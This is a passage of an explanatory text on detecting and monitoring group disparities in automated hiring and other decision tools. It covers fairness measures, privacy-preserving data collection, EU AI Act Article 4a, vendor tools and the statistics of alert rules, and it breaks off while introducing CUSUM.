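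A screening tool is easier to monitor than a loan officer in one respect, because its decision depends only on the fields it receives. Chen and colleagues show that if the proxy model uses all of those fields to predict group membership, counting each person as a fraction of each group gives the correct disparity in large samples. But no census publishes ethnicity by job history and exam results, so the employer would need to build the model from applicants who had stated their group. Even a few hundred such answers would help, since they would show how often the proxy is wrong and whether the tool treats mislabelled applicants differently.

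### Perceived race at Airbnb

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, records the race that others perceive guests to be. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* that perceived race is the right thing to measure because discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another. This reasoning applies well to hosts who could see a guest's name and photograph, but less well to a screening tool, which may disadvantage people because of their schools or career breaks without any information about how they look.

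The company's system, Project Lighthouse, covers only the United States and works in steps:

1. A data scientist counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. Software makes these counts less precise, or removes some, until each guest's row matches those of at least k − 1 other guests. This property is k-anonymity.
3. Airbnb encrypts the photographs and first names for an outside research partner in such a way that Airbnb itself cannot decrypt them and match them to the anonymised rows.
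4. The partner records a perceived race for each photograph and name.
5. Software alters some of these judgements so that every set of matching rows contains at least p different values, a property called p-sensitivity. Otherwise, if the partner had perceived everyone in a set as Black, anyone who knew that a guest was in the set would know that guest's perceived race.
6. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team compares acceptance rates across the groups.

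The design prevents an intruder from learning a guest's perceived race with certainty, but it still allows informed guesses. It also makes the measurements less sensitive. In simulations, the smallest change the team could reliably detect grew by up to 20%. Offsetting a 20% increase would require about 44% more data.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) contains the most recent published results. In 2021, guests whom the partner perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022) reports that the 2021 findings came from a sample of 750,000 reservation requests.

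The disparity looks worse when measured by failed bookings. Booking attempts by guests perceived as Black failed 1.46 times as often as those by guests perceived as white in 2021, and still 1.37 times as often in 2023. Airbnb attributes the improvement to several changes, including wider access to instant booking, which needs no approval from the host, and more prominent reminders to hosts about pending requests. The update reports no experiment that separates the effects of these changes. Lighthouse shows that a large company can measure racial disparities repeatedly without attaching a race to anyone's account, though it mostly measures decisions made by human hosts.

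### Counting without seeing individual answers

Cryptography can protect self-reported answers in a similar way. In a technique called secret sharing, each applicant's device turns the answer into two numbers that look random. Suppose 1 stands for group B, 0 stands for group A, and only the last two digits of a sum count. An applicant from group B might send 57 to the employer and 44 to an independent body, which add up to 101 and so count as 1. An applicant from group A might send 83 and 17, which add up to 100 and so count as 0. Neither recipient can learn the applicant's group from its own number.

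The employer then adds up its numbers for the two applicants the tool selected and keeps only the last two digits, so 57 + 83 = 140 becomes 40. The independent body does the same with its own numbers and gets 44 + 17 = 61. The two totals add up to 101, which becomes 1, so one of the two selected applicants belongs to group B. With larger numbers, the same procedure would show that 96 of the 576 people selected came from group B.

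A simpler arrangement uses a trusted intermediary that holds the group data, receives the decisions and returns only the totals. Xin and colleagues, citing work by the British government, suggest that such intermediaries will often be more reliable than proxies. Both arrangements count only people who answered, and a total can expose someone if just one member of a group applied that month. They also prevent the employer from examining the individual cases behind a disparity, unless it plans that comparison in advance.

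### What Article 4a of the AI Act allows

The European Union's July 2026 amendments added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, relying on the GDPR's exception for matters of "substantial public interest". Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Legislators extended it because deployers can also cause bias, and because systems outside the high-risk category, such as some tools that score applications for public permits, can prevent people from getting services.

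Paragraph 1 covers providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 covers deployers of high-risk systems, together with providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The employer with the screening tool therefore falls under paragraph 2, and would do so even if the tool did not count as high-risk. It may "exceptionally" process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. All of these conditions apply:

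- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the employer controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
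- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The EU's data protection authorities had recommended such limits in a joint opinion in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary, they called for keeping the test of strict necessity, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the employer can use the permission now, more than a year before its oversight duties begin.

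These conditions fit a one-off investigation better than monthly monitoring, because "exceptionally" does not easily describe something that happens every month. An employer that deletes its group data after a correction has to collect new data to find out whether the correction lasted. Keeping the monthly totals would help the employer track trends, and totals for large groups do not identify anyone.

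It is also unclear whether the first condition requires an employer to try a proxy before asking people directly. The accuracy tests suggest that a proxy would often fail to do the job "effectively". A proxy might not avoid the GDPR either, because an estimate of a named person's ethnicity is still information about their ethnicity.

The ban on access by other parties is the hardest condition to reconcile with the privacy designs described above. Airbnb's method and the trusted intermediary design both rely on an outside party. A contractor acting solely on the employer's instructions might not count as another party, but Article 4a leaves this unclear. There is a stronger case that secret sharing complies, because the independent body never holds anything it can read.

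### Whether to collect the data at all

One argument for collecting data on group membership is that a tool can disadvantage a group without ever receiving that data. If an employer refuses to record ethnicity, the tool can still infer it from postcodes and schools, and the employer lacks the data it needs to notice. Xin and colleagues point out that rules meant to ensure fairness often restrict the data needed to test for it. They regard proxy results as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination, so self-reported data is the stronger evidence when a disparity leads to a dispute.

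The privacy objection is that a list of people by ethnicity or religion is dangerous in itself, because an employee could misuse it or a thief could publish it. Basu and colleagues add that a disclosure can do harm even if the information is wrong, which matters for proxies because they are often wrong. The objection is strongest against named records that many people can open, and much weaker against totals produced by a separate team or a cryptographic procedure. The case for collecting group data seems stronger for an employer that can arrange such a separation.

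Separation does not address the objection to the categories themselves, because someone must choose them even if the count is perfectly secret. Partnership on AI warns that collecting demographic data can reinforce oppressive norms. An employer can let applicants tick several boxes or describe themselves in their own words, but this makes the groups smaller, so their selection rates vary more from month to month by chance.

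## How records become measures of disparity

Once the employer has a decision and a group for each applicant, it can calculate disparity in several ways. The same decisions can look equal by one measure and unequal by another.

Suppose the employer also knew which applicants were qualified, including those the tool rejected, although in practice it would not. In group A 40% are qualified, and in group B 32%. The tool selects 60% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified. Over five months, which give whole numbers of people, the totals are:

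| Five months | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 1,920 | 384 |
| Qualified, rejected | 1,280 | 256 |
| Unqualified, selected | 480 | 96 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 4,320 | 1,264 |
| All applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |

### Five measures of the same decisions

The demographic parity difference is group A's selection rate minus group B's. Like the selection ratio, it takes no account of who was qualified.

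Equal opportunity holds if qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups. Equalized odds also requires unqualified applicants to have the same chance of selection in both groups. Predictive parity holds if the same share of selected applicants is qualified in each group. In the formulas below, P stands for a share of the group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
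|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | P(selected) for A − P(selected) for B | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Selection ratio | P(selected) for B ÷ P(selected) for A | 30% | 24% | 0.80 |
| Equal opportunity | P(selected, given qualified) | 60% | 60% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | The line above, and P(selected, given unqualified) | 60%, 10% | 60%, 7.1% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | P(qualified, given selected) | 80% | 80% | Holds |

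An employer that monitored only equal opportunity or predictive parity would report no disparity. The tool fails equalized odds because its false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it selects, is 10% in group A and 7.1% in group B. An unqualified applicant from group A is about 1.4 times as likely to reach an interview as one from group B.

The measures also need different records. The demographic parity difference and the selection ratio need only each applicant's group and the decision made. Predictive parity also needs outcomes, but only for the people selected, whom the employer will eventually interview. Equal opportunity and equalized odds need outcomes for rejected applicants as well.

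### Why the measures conflict

The false positive rates in the example had to differ. The tool selects 60% of group B's 640 qualified applicants, which is 384 people. For 80% of the people selected to be qualified, the tool must select 480 in total, including 96 who are unqualified. Those 96 are 7.1% of group B's 1,360 unqualified applicants. The same steps for group A give 480 out of 4,800, or 10%.

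Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed this as an equation that holds for any yes-or-no decision rule:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects, and FPR is the false positive rate. For group A the equation gives an FPR of (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 0.60 = 10%. For group B only p changes, to 0.32, and the FPR drops to 7.1%. Two groups with different base rates cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR unless the tool makes no mistakes.

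The selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR) ÷ PPV, which for group A is 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 30%. When equal opportunity and predictive parity both hold, the groups have the same FNR and PPV, so the selection ratio is the ratio of their p values, 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 0.80.

Leaving aside whether the law would allow it, if the employer lowered the pass mark for group B until the selection rates were equal, it would select 120 more people from that group over the five months. If half of them were qualified, this would create gaps in two measures that had been equal: the tool would select 69% of the qualified people in group B, against 60% in group A, and 74% of the people it selected from group B would be qualified, against 80% in group A.

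Chouldechova's result came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the labels satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were accurate. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. A false positive from such a tool can keep a defendant in jail, whereas one in hiring gives an applicant an undeserved interview.

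Other pairs of measures conflict too. Equalized odds would hold in the screening example if the tool selected 60% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in both groups. Group B's selection rate would then be 0.32 × 60% + 0.68 × 10% = 26%, and the selection ratio would be only 0.87. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) sets out the general case for scores. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can have any two of these three properties: both groups have the same distribution of scores, equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and a given score corresponds to the same chance of being qualified in both groups.

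They also prove that no finite checklist of measures can certify a tool as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy every measure on the list and still fail another, even when the base rates are equal. However, that other measure could be one that nobody cares about, such as the average of some obscure combination of exam dates and postcodes. So although the theorem is a good reason to distrust a "certified fair" label, it gives little reason to stop measuring.

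*Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 paper, answers that the impossibility theorems concern exact equality. It cites a study of 18 real-world datasets in which many models came close to equality on several conflicting measures at once. The screening tool partly fits this pattern. Its false positive rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points, which many employers would tolerate, but its selection ratio is still 0.80.

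### Choosing a measure

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of measure on how the system is used. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most, because missing someone is the worst error. For detention, equal false positive rates matter more, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs a score that means the same thing for each group.

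By that reasoning, an employer whose tool rejects people before anyone reads their applications should monitor equal opportunity. But that measure requires outcomes for rejected applicants, so most employers will use selection rates instead. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that researchers without outcome data often do the same, and advises them to look for signs of unequal base rates before interpreting the result.

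The base rates may be wrong, for instance if they come from managers who underrate group B. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a related result from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured with data from an audit study.

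The selection ratio and predictive parity are a sensible pair of measures for the screening tool because the employer can calculate both. Neither would show whether the tool rejects a larger share of capable applicants in one group than in the other, so the employer would still need to interview some randomly chosen rejected applicants.

### How totals hide disparities

So far the employer has treated all its vacancies as one. In another month the 2,000 applicants apply for two roles:

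| | Group A | Group B | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role X | 240 of 400 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Role Y | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both roles | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 145 of 400 (36%) | 1.21 |

Group B does worse than group A in each role but better overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because three-quarters of group B applied for role X, where the tool selects the highest share of applicants, while three-quarters of group A applied for role Y. If the tool had selected group B at group A's rate in each role, 200 people from group B would have reached an interview instead of 145. A dashboard that displayed only the bottom row would make group B appear to have the advantage.

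The overall ratio can also show a disparity when the tool treats both groups identically. In the original month, the tool selected 480 people from group A and 96 from group B. Suppose it selected 60% of applicants for role X and 20% for role Y in both groups, but only 40 people from group B applied for role X and 360 for role Y. It would select 24 and 72 of them, for the same total of 96. The ratio of 0.80 would then be due entirely to which roles people applied for.

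That would not show that the process was fair. If recruiters or the tool had steered group B towards role Y, breaking the figures down by role would hide the disparity the employer ought to find. The employer needs both the overall and by-role figures, and some idea of how people came to apply for each role.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which Stanford University (2026) publicised in June, found racial disparities in hiring software. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

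The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Employers usually rejected applicants who were not recommended.

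Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest selection ratio is therefore 0.90, which is too high to prompt scrutiny. Earlier research by pymetrics also found no cause for scrutiny in pooled figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio to the most selected group was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. For Black applicants, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) met both conditions, as did 47 of 883 (5.3%) for Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian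 applicants. At the most selected group's rates, the models would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

Sorting the positions into broad occupations still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In business and financial jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.83 overall, yet 16 of the 115 positions showed adverse impact. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports Bana's explanation that the average looks balanced if a model selects too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs.

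Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They note that New York City's official example of a bias audit for hiring tools appears to merge data across positions and even across employers.

The researchers do not know why the disparities appeared even though the games contain no overt demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it produced. They could not measure how good the applicants were, so they could not assess equal opportunity or predictive parity. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers had to leave out many affected people and positions. They expect their totals to be too low as a result, although missing answers can distort a selection rate in either direction.

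The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, a pattern that no single employer's monitor could detect. That is more than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same performance. The study compared this result with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

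The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models to find out whether rejected people had applied for the wrong jobs. Each of the 939 people with usable results would have been recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. But when the researchers simulated people applying only for jobs connected to their earlier choices, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

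### Combinations of characteristics

Splitting applicants by two characteristics at once can reveal as much as splitting them by role. Suppose half of each group in the original month were women:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 208 of 800 (26%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 288 of 1,000 (28.8%) |
| Women | 272 of 800 (34%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 288 of 1,000 (28.8%) |
| All | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | 576 of 2,000 (28.8%) |

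A monitor that compared men with women would show equal selection rates, and one that compared the groups would show a ratio of 0.80. Neither would show that the tool selects only 8% of the women in group B.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, by analogy with drawing electoral boundaries to produce a desired result. In their example, a tool selects all Black men and all white women and nobody else, so it selects half of each sex and half of each race. Fiddler AI, which sells observability software, uses a similar example in its documentation and recommends tracking outcomes and performance for each subgroup.

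An auditor can check every combination of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 80 subgroups, with an average of 25 applicants and about seven selections each per month. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, but show that ordinary machine-learning methods can search for it in practice. They also warn that an auditor has to limit in advance which subgroups count, because any imperfect tool is "unfair" to the subgroup made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

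Small subgroups also provide little data for measuring disparities. In one of the tests in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), combining race, sex, age and country of origin left about 20 training examples in each subgroup, of which about five had the favourable outcome. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the decisions about a group of a given size must be to provide evidence of a disparity. The screening tool rejects 71.2% of all applicants, so even the rejection of all eight members of a subgroup would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

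*KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict 16 diseases, found the widest gaps in combined groups, where it had the least evidence. The gap across combinations of race and insurance type averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers had planned significance tests only for single characteristics. The gap by race alone was 0.27 and was statistically significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap by food security (reliable access to food) was smaller, at 0.19, but significant for all 16. The racial gap was significant for fewer diseases because the smallest racial group contained only about nine people with the disease. *KAISEN* concludes that such an audit cannot distinguish the absence of a disparity from a lack of data, and that the audit report should state this.

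Searching many subgroups also produces false alarms. Auditors often flag a combination of characteristics when its gap is wider than the gap for either characteristic alone. But if women's selection rate is 5 points lower than men's and group B's is 6 points lower than group A's, women in group B will be about 11 points behind men in group A even if the two characteristics don't interact. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which examines audits of language models, tested this criterion on artificial data and found that it wrongly flagged 66 subgroups per dataset. A method that first predicted each subgroup's result by adding the separate effects wrongly flagged 0.09 per dataset and found 84% of the real interactions. Across 738 subgroups in actual audits, the common criterion flagged 7.1% and the newer method 3.0%.

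In the table, adding up the separate effects would predict a selection rate of 24% for women in group B, because sex has no overall effect. The actual rate is only 8%, so being both a woman and in group B has an effect of its own. Knowing whether a gap comes from the combination or from separate effects helps the employer look for a cause. It matters less to the applicants, because two separate penalties that total 11 points put a woman as far behind as a single 11-point penalty.

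### What DataRobot calculates

DataRobot sells software for building and monitoring predictive models. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference* lists eight measures. For each one, the software divides every group's result by the highest group's result to get a "fairness value" between 0 and 1. Applied to the five months of screening decisions, the formulas give:

| DataRobot's name | What it compares | Lowest fairness value |
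|---|---|---|
| Proportional Parity | Selection rates | 0.80 |
| Equal Parity | Numbers of people selected | 0.20 |
| Favorable Class Balance | Average scores of qualified people | Needs scores |
| Unfavorable Class Balance | Average scores of unqualified people | Needs scores |
| True Favorable Rate Parity | Share of qualified people selected | 1.00 |
| True Unfavorable Rate Parity | Share of unqualified people rejected | 0.97 |
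| Favorable Predictive Value Parity | Share of selected people who are qualified | 1.00 |
| Unfavorable Predictive Value Parity | Share of rejected people who are unqualified | 0.93 |

The default threshold of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, though DataRobot's documentation wrongly calls the rule a law. The screening tool scores exactly 0.8 under Proportional Parity and well above that under every measure of accuracy in the table.

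True Unfavorable Rate Parity is 0.97 because the software compares the rates of correct rejections, 90% in group A and 92.9% in group B. Dividing the false positive rates from the same decisions, 7.1% by 10%, would give 0.71, which is below the threshold. Ratios of large percentages tend to be close to 1, so an employer should check the underlying rates before relying on the fairness value.

In DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, the customer chooses one primary measure for a model in use. The characteristics monitored must be categories, so age must be entered in bands. Measures that compare decisions with outcomes also need an "association ID", a shared case number that lets the software match an outcome to an earlier decision. The software classes a model as "Failing" according to how many characteristics fall below the threshold, with a default limit of two. A severe disparity by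 ethnicity alone would not count as failing unless the customer changed the setting.

The software monitors only models that give a yes-or-no answer, according to DataRobot's *Fairness* page. Its charts break results down by one characteristic at a time. To see results for women in group B, the employer would have to add a column to its data combining sex and group.

### Writing a measure as a rule

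FairMon, a free tool from researchers in Germany, lets users write their own measures. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, built it on RTLola, a language for describing what a monitor should calculate from a continuous stream of records. They added commands for probabilities, so that a rule closely resembles the mathematical definition. An employer that wanted a warning whenever selection rates differed by more than 5 points could write:

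`trigger abs(selected.prob(given: groupB) - selected.prob(given: ¬groupB)) > 0.05`

The symbol ¬ means "not", and "abs" removes any minus sign. The screening tool's difference of 0.06 would trigger the warning. Another setting limits the calculation to a window such as the last 30 days, and a separate one pulls the estimate towards an expected value when there are few records. FairMon plots the results as they change and marks each violation with a red bar.

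Short rules are easier to check, but users can still write the wrong one. Baumeister and colleagues print a single-line rule for equalized odds that compares only people without the outcome, so it covers only the false positive half of the definition. The employer would need a second rule for qualified applicants. On COMPAS data, where the monitor has to wait two years before it can check whether someone reoffended, the new commands shortened the rule for true positives from 30 lines to 13.

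The researchers also connected FairMon to a public database of moderation decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report the reasons for each decision, such as removing content, and whether software made it. FairMon calculated the daily share of the Google Play app store's decisions that were automated in December 2025, for each content language. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German, it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends.

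Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators and too much automation. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation. But the figures show only who or what made each decision, not how often the decisions were wrong, so they do not reveal whether German speakers were better or worse off. They do show that outsiders can monitor a company's decisions without its help if the law makes it publish the records.

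### Looking for similar people treated differently

All these measures compare groups. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever groups they belong to. Monitoring it requires no group data, but someone has to define "similar".

At the SPIN 2024 conference, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, presented a monitor that invents people for comparison. In their hypothetical case, a university scores applicants for a doctoral programme on the rank of their last university, their grades and a test result. An employee can overrule the scores. When a real applicant arrives, the monitor works as follows:

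1. It makes up an applicant whose details differ slightly from the real one's, and has the scoring system score both.
2. It looks up the largest difference in scores that the university's rules allow for two people that much alike, and subtracts the actual difference.
3. It changes the invented applicant's details and repeats the comparison, favouring changes that make the result worse.
4. When time runs out, it displays the worst case it found.

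If the rules allow a difference of 5 points and the two scores are 20 points apart, the monitor subtracts 20 from 5 to get −15, then divides by the limit of 5 to get −3. This means the difference is four times the limit. A negative result proves a violation, but a positive one does not prove compliance, because the search may have missed a worse case.

In Baum and colleagues' invented example, the monitor flags 3 of 4,096 applicants. One has a low score, but her hypothetical counterpart from the university ranked immediately below hers would have passed. The employee investigates and finds that most students at the applicant's university are people of colour. Another flagged applicant's score turns out to be far too high. Baum and colleagues say that the approach still needs testing with real users and that choosing suitable rules for similarity is an open research problem.

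An employer could use this monitor only if the software company let it run thousands of invented applications through the hiring tool. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, Clemont, that doesn't need invented applications. It compares each new decision with all past ones and shows a human every earlier case that was similar but had a different result. Clemont found violations in most of the paper's tests, including some with models trained to avoid them. But it has to store every past decision, whereas a group monitor can keep running totals and delete the rest. It can also find a problem only if two sufficiently similar people have applied.

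Any tool with a pass mark will accept some people and reject others who are nearly identical, such as applicants who score 70 and 69 when the mark is 70. Comparing scores instead of decisions avoids flagging every such pair.

Neither monitor replaces a comparison of groups. Suppose the screening tool deducts one point for every month of a career break, and people in group B have longer breaks. Two applicants whose breaks differ by a month get scores one point apart, which any reasonable rule would allow. The individual-fairness monitor would not flag them, but the selection ratio could still be 0.80.

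## When a disparity should raise an alert

The selection ratio of 0.80 describes one month's applicants. The same tool would have produced a slightly different ratio with a different 2,000 people, so the employer needs a rule for deciding when a gap is too large, or has lasted too long, to explain by chance. Requiring a larger or longer-lasting gap before raising an alert reduces false alerts but lets more real disparities continue.

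### How uncertain one month's ratio is

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a ratio of two selection rates, the usual method works with logarithms:

1. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √((1 − 0.30)/480 + (1 − 0.24)/96) = 0.097 on the logarithmic scale.
2. Multiplying by 1.96, the number of standard errors that covers 95% of a bell curve, gives 0.19.
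3. Since e^0.19 is 1.21, the interval runs from 0.80 ÷ 1.21 = 0.66 to 0.80 × 1.21 = 0.97.

The month's figures are therefore compatible with a tool that gives group B anywhere from two-thirds of group A's chances to almost equal chances. The interval excludes 1.00, which is fairly good evidence of some disparity, but the true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, which has only 400 applicants. Doubling the number of applicants from group A would hardly narrow the interval.

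### False alerts from an even-handed tool

The simplest rule is to alert whenever the ratio falls below 0.80. Suppose the tool selects 30% of both groups in the long run. The rule then fires when group B's rate in the window is less than four-fifths of group A's. On average, group B's rate exceeds that level by 30% − 24% = 6 percentage points. The standard deviation of this difference in a monthly window is

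√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400 + 0.8² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,600) = 2.5 points.

With a monthly window, a false alert occurs only when there is a deviation of about 2.4 standard deviations, which happens in about 0.7% of months. A weekly window has roughly a quarter as many applicants, which doubles the standard deviation to 4.9 points. A deviation of 1.2 standard deviations is then enough to trigger a false alert, and that happens in about 11% of weeks.

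With weekly checks, the employer should expect five or six false alerts a year, and the chance of having none is below 1%. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alert in a year is about 8%.

| Group B's true selection rate | True ratio | Monthly windows that alert | Weekly windows that alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 24% | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 21% | 0.70 | 91% | 75% |

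The middle row shows another weakness of the rule. When the true ratio is exactly 0.80, the rule raises an alert about half the time, however large the window.

### Real disparities missed in small groups

The employer could alert only when a gap is statistically significant, meaning more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This limits false alerts to about 5% of windows at any window size, but it misses real gaps. If the true rates are 30% and 24%, the test detects the gap in about two out of three monthly windows and fewer than one in four weekly windows.

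A sample-size calculation shows how much data the employer needs for an 80% chance of detection. With four applicants from group A for each one from group B, the number needed from group B is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.06² = 512,

where 0.84 is the value for an 80% chance. The employer reaches that number in five or six weeks. A gap of 3 points would need about 2,200 applicants from group B, or more than five months, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

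If a group sends only 20 applicants a month, detecting the 6-point gap takes about 20 months. The comparison requires about 400 people from that group, even with 1,600 a month from group A.

In very small groups, selection rates can also change only in large steps. Among five applicants, the tool can select 20% or 40% but not 30%, so if group A's rate is 30%, the closest possible ratios to it are 0.67 and 1.33. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes this "jaggedness" in accuracy, precision and other common metrics, and warns that sample size alone can exaggerate or hide disparities.

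### Average gaps without any bias

A dashboard that displays the size of a gap without its direction has a further problem. Chance sometimes favours group A and sometimes group B, so the signed gap averages zero when the tool is even-handed. Without the minus signs, the gaps no longer cancel. For two groups of n people with the same selection rate p, the average absolute gap is about

0.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).

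When two groups of equal size have the same underlying selection rate of 30%, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 5 percentage points for groups of 100 and 10 points for groups of 25. A dashboard that averaged these absolute gaps over a year would show a steady disparity where none existed.

The distortion grows with the number of groups. Many tools report the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Among ten groups of 100 people with identical true rates, that difference still averages about 14 percentage points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summary measures, five of them from research papers or open-source tools, and found that chance inflates them all. They also showed that the expected measured variance between groups exactly equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates.

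That result suggests estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it. A confidence interval for the corrected figure is harder to calculate, because the standard technique, the bootstrap, recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the records, which adds chance variation of its own. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a second correction. On a standard dataset of American incomes, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant disparities in a model's performance, but the corrected one did not.

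### Confidence intervals for each window

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers one of the better-documented commercial alert rules in a service called SageMaker Clarify. As AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* explains, the customer picks a measure, an allowed range and a checking interval. In its example, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions may lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the service checks it every two days:

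1. The service calculates the measure from the window's data.
2. It uses the bootstrap to build a confidence interval around the result.
3. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

For the screening tool, the monthly gap of 6 points has an interval of about 1 to 11 points. This gap does not trigger an alert with AWS's example range, and it still would not if the employer tightened the range to 5 points either way, because the interval overlaps that range too. With the tighter range, the observed gap would have to reach about 9.5 points in a monthly window, or 13.5 in a weekly one, to trigger an alert.

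The guarantee covers one window at a time. If the true gap sits exactly at the edge of the allowed range, a 95% interval gives a false alert in about 2.5% of windows, and the chance of at least one false alert grows over the year. The method assumes that applicants are independent of each other and that the window holds enough of them for a bell curve to fit.

Checking each window separately delays alerts because it ignores data from earlier windows. With a 5-point range, a lasting gap of 6 points would trigger an alert in about one month out of 14, and a lasting gap of 8 points in about one month out of four.

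AWS also infers too much from the absence of an alert. According to its documentation, the true value is "likely" to be within the allowed range when the confidence interval overlaps that range. But if a window includes only a dozen applicants from group B, the interval is so wide that it nearly always overlaps. An employer should treat such a result as a lack of data rather than as evidence that the disparity is acceptable.

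Amazon closed Model Monitor, the service that runs these checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can keep using it, and anyone else can program the same rule in a few lines of code.

### Adding up small excesses

A gap that is slightly too large every month is more worrying than any one of those months suggests. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that keeps a running total of the excess:

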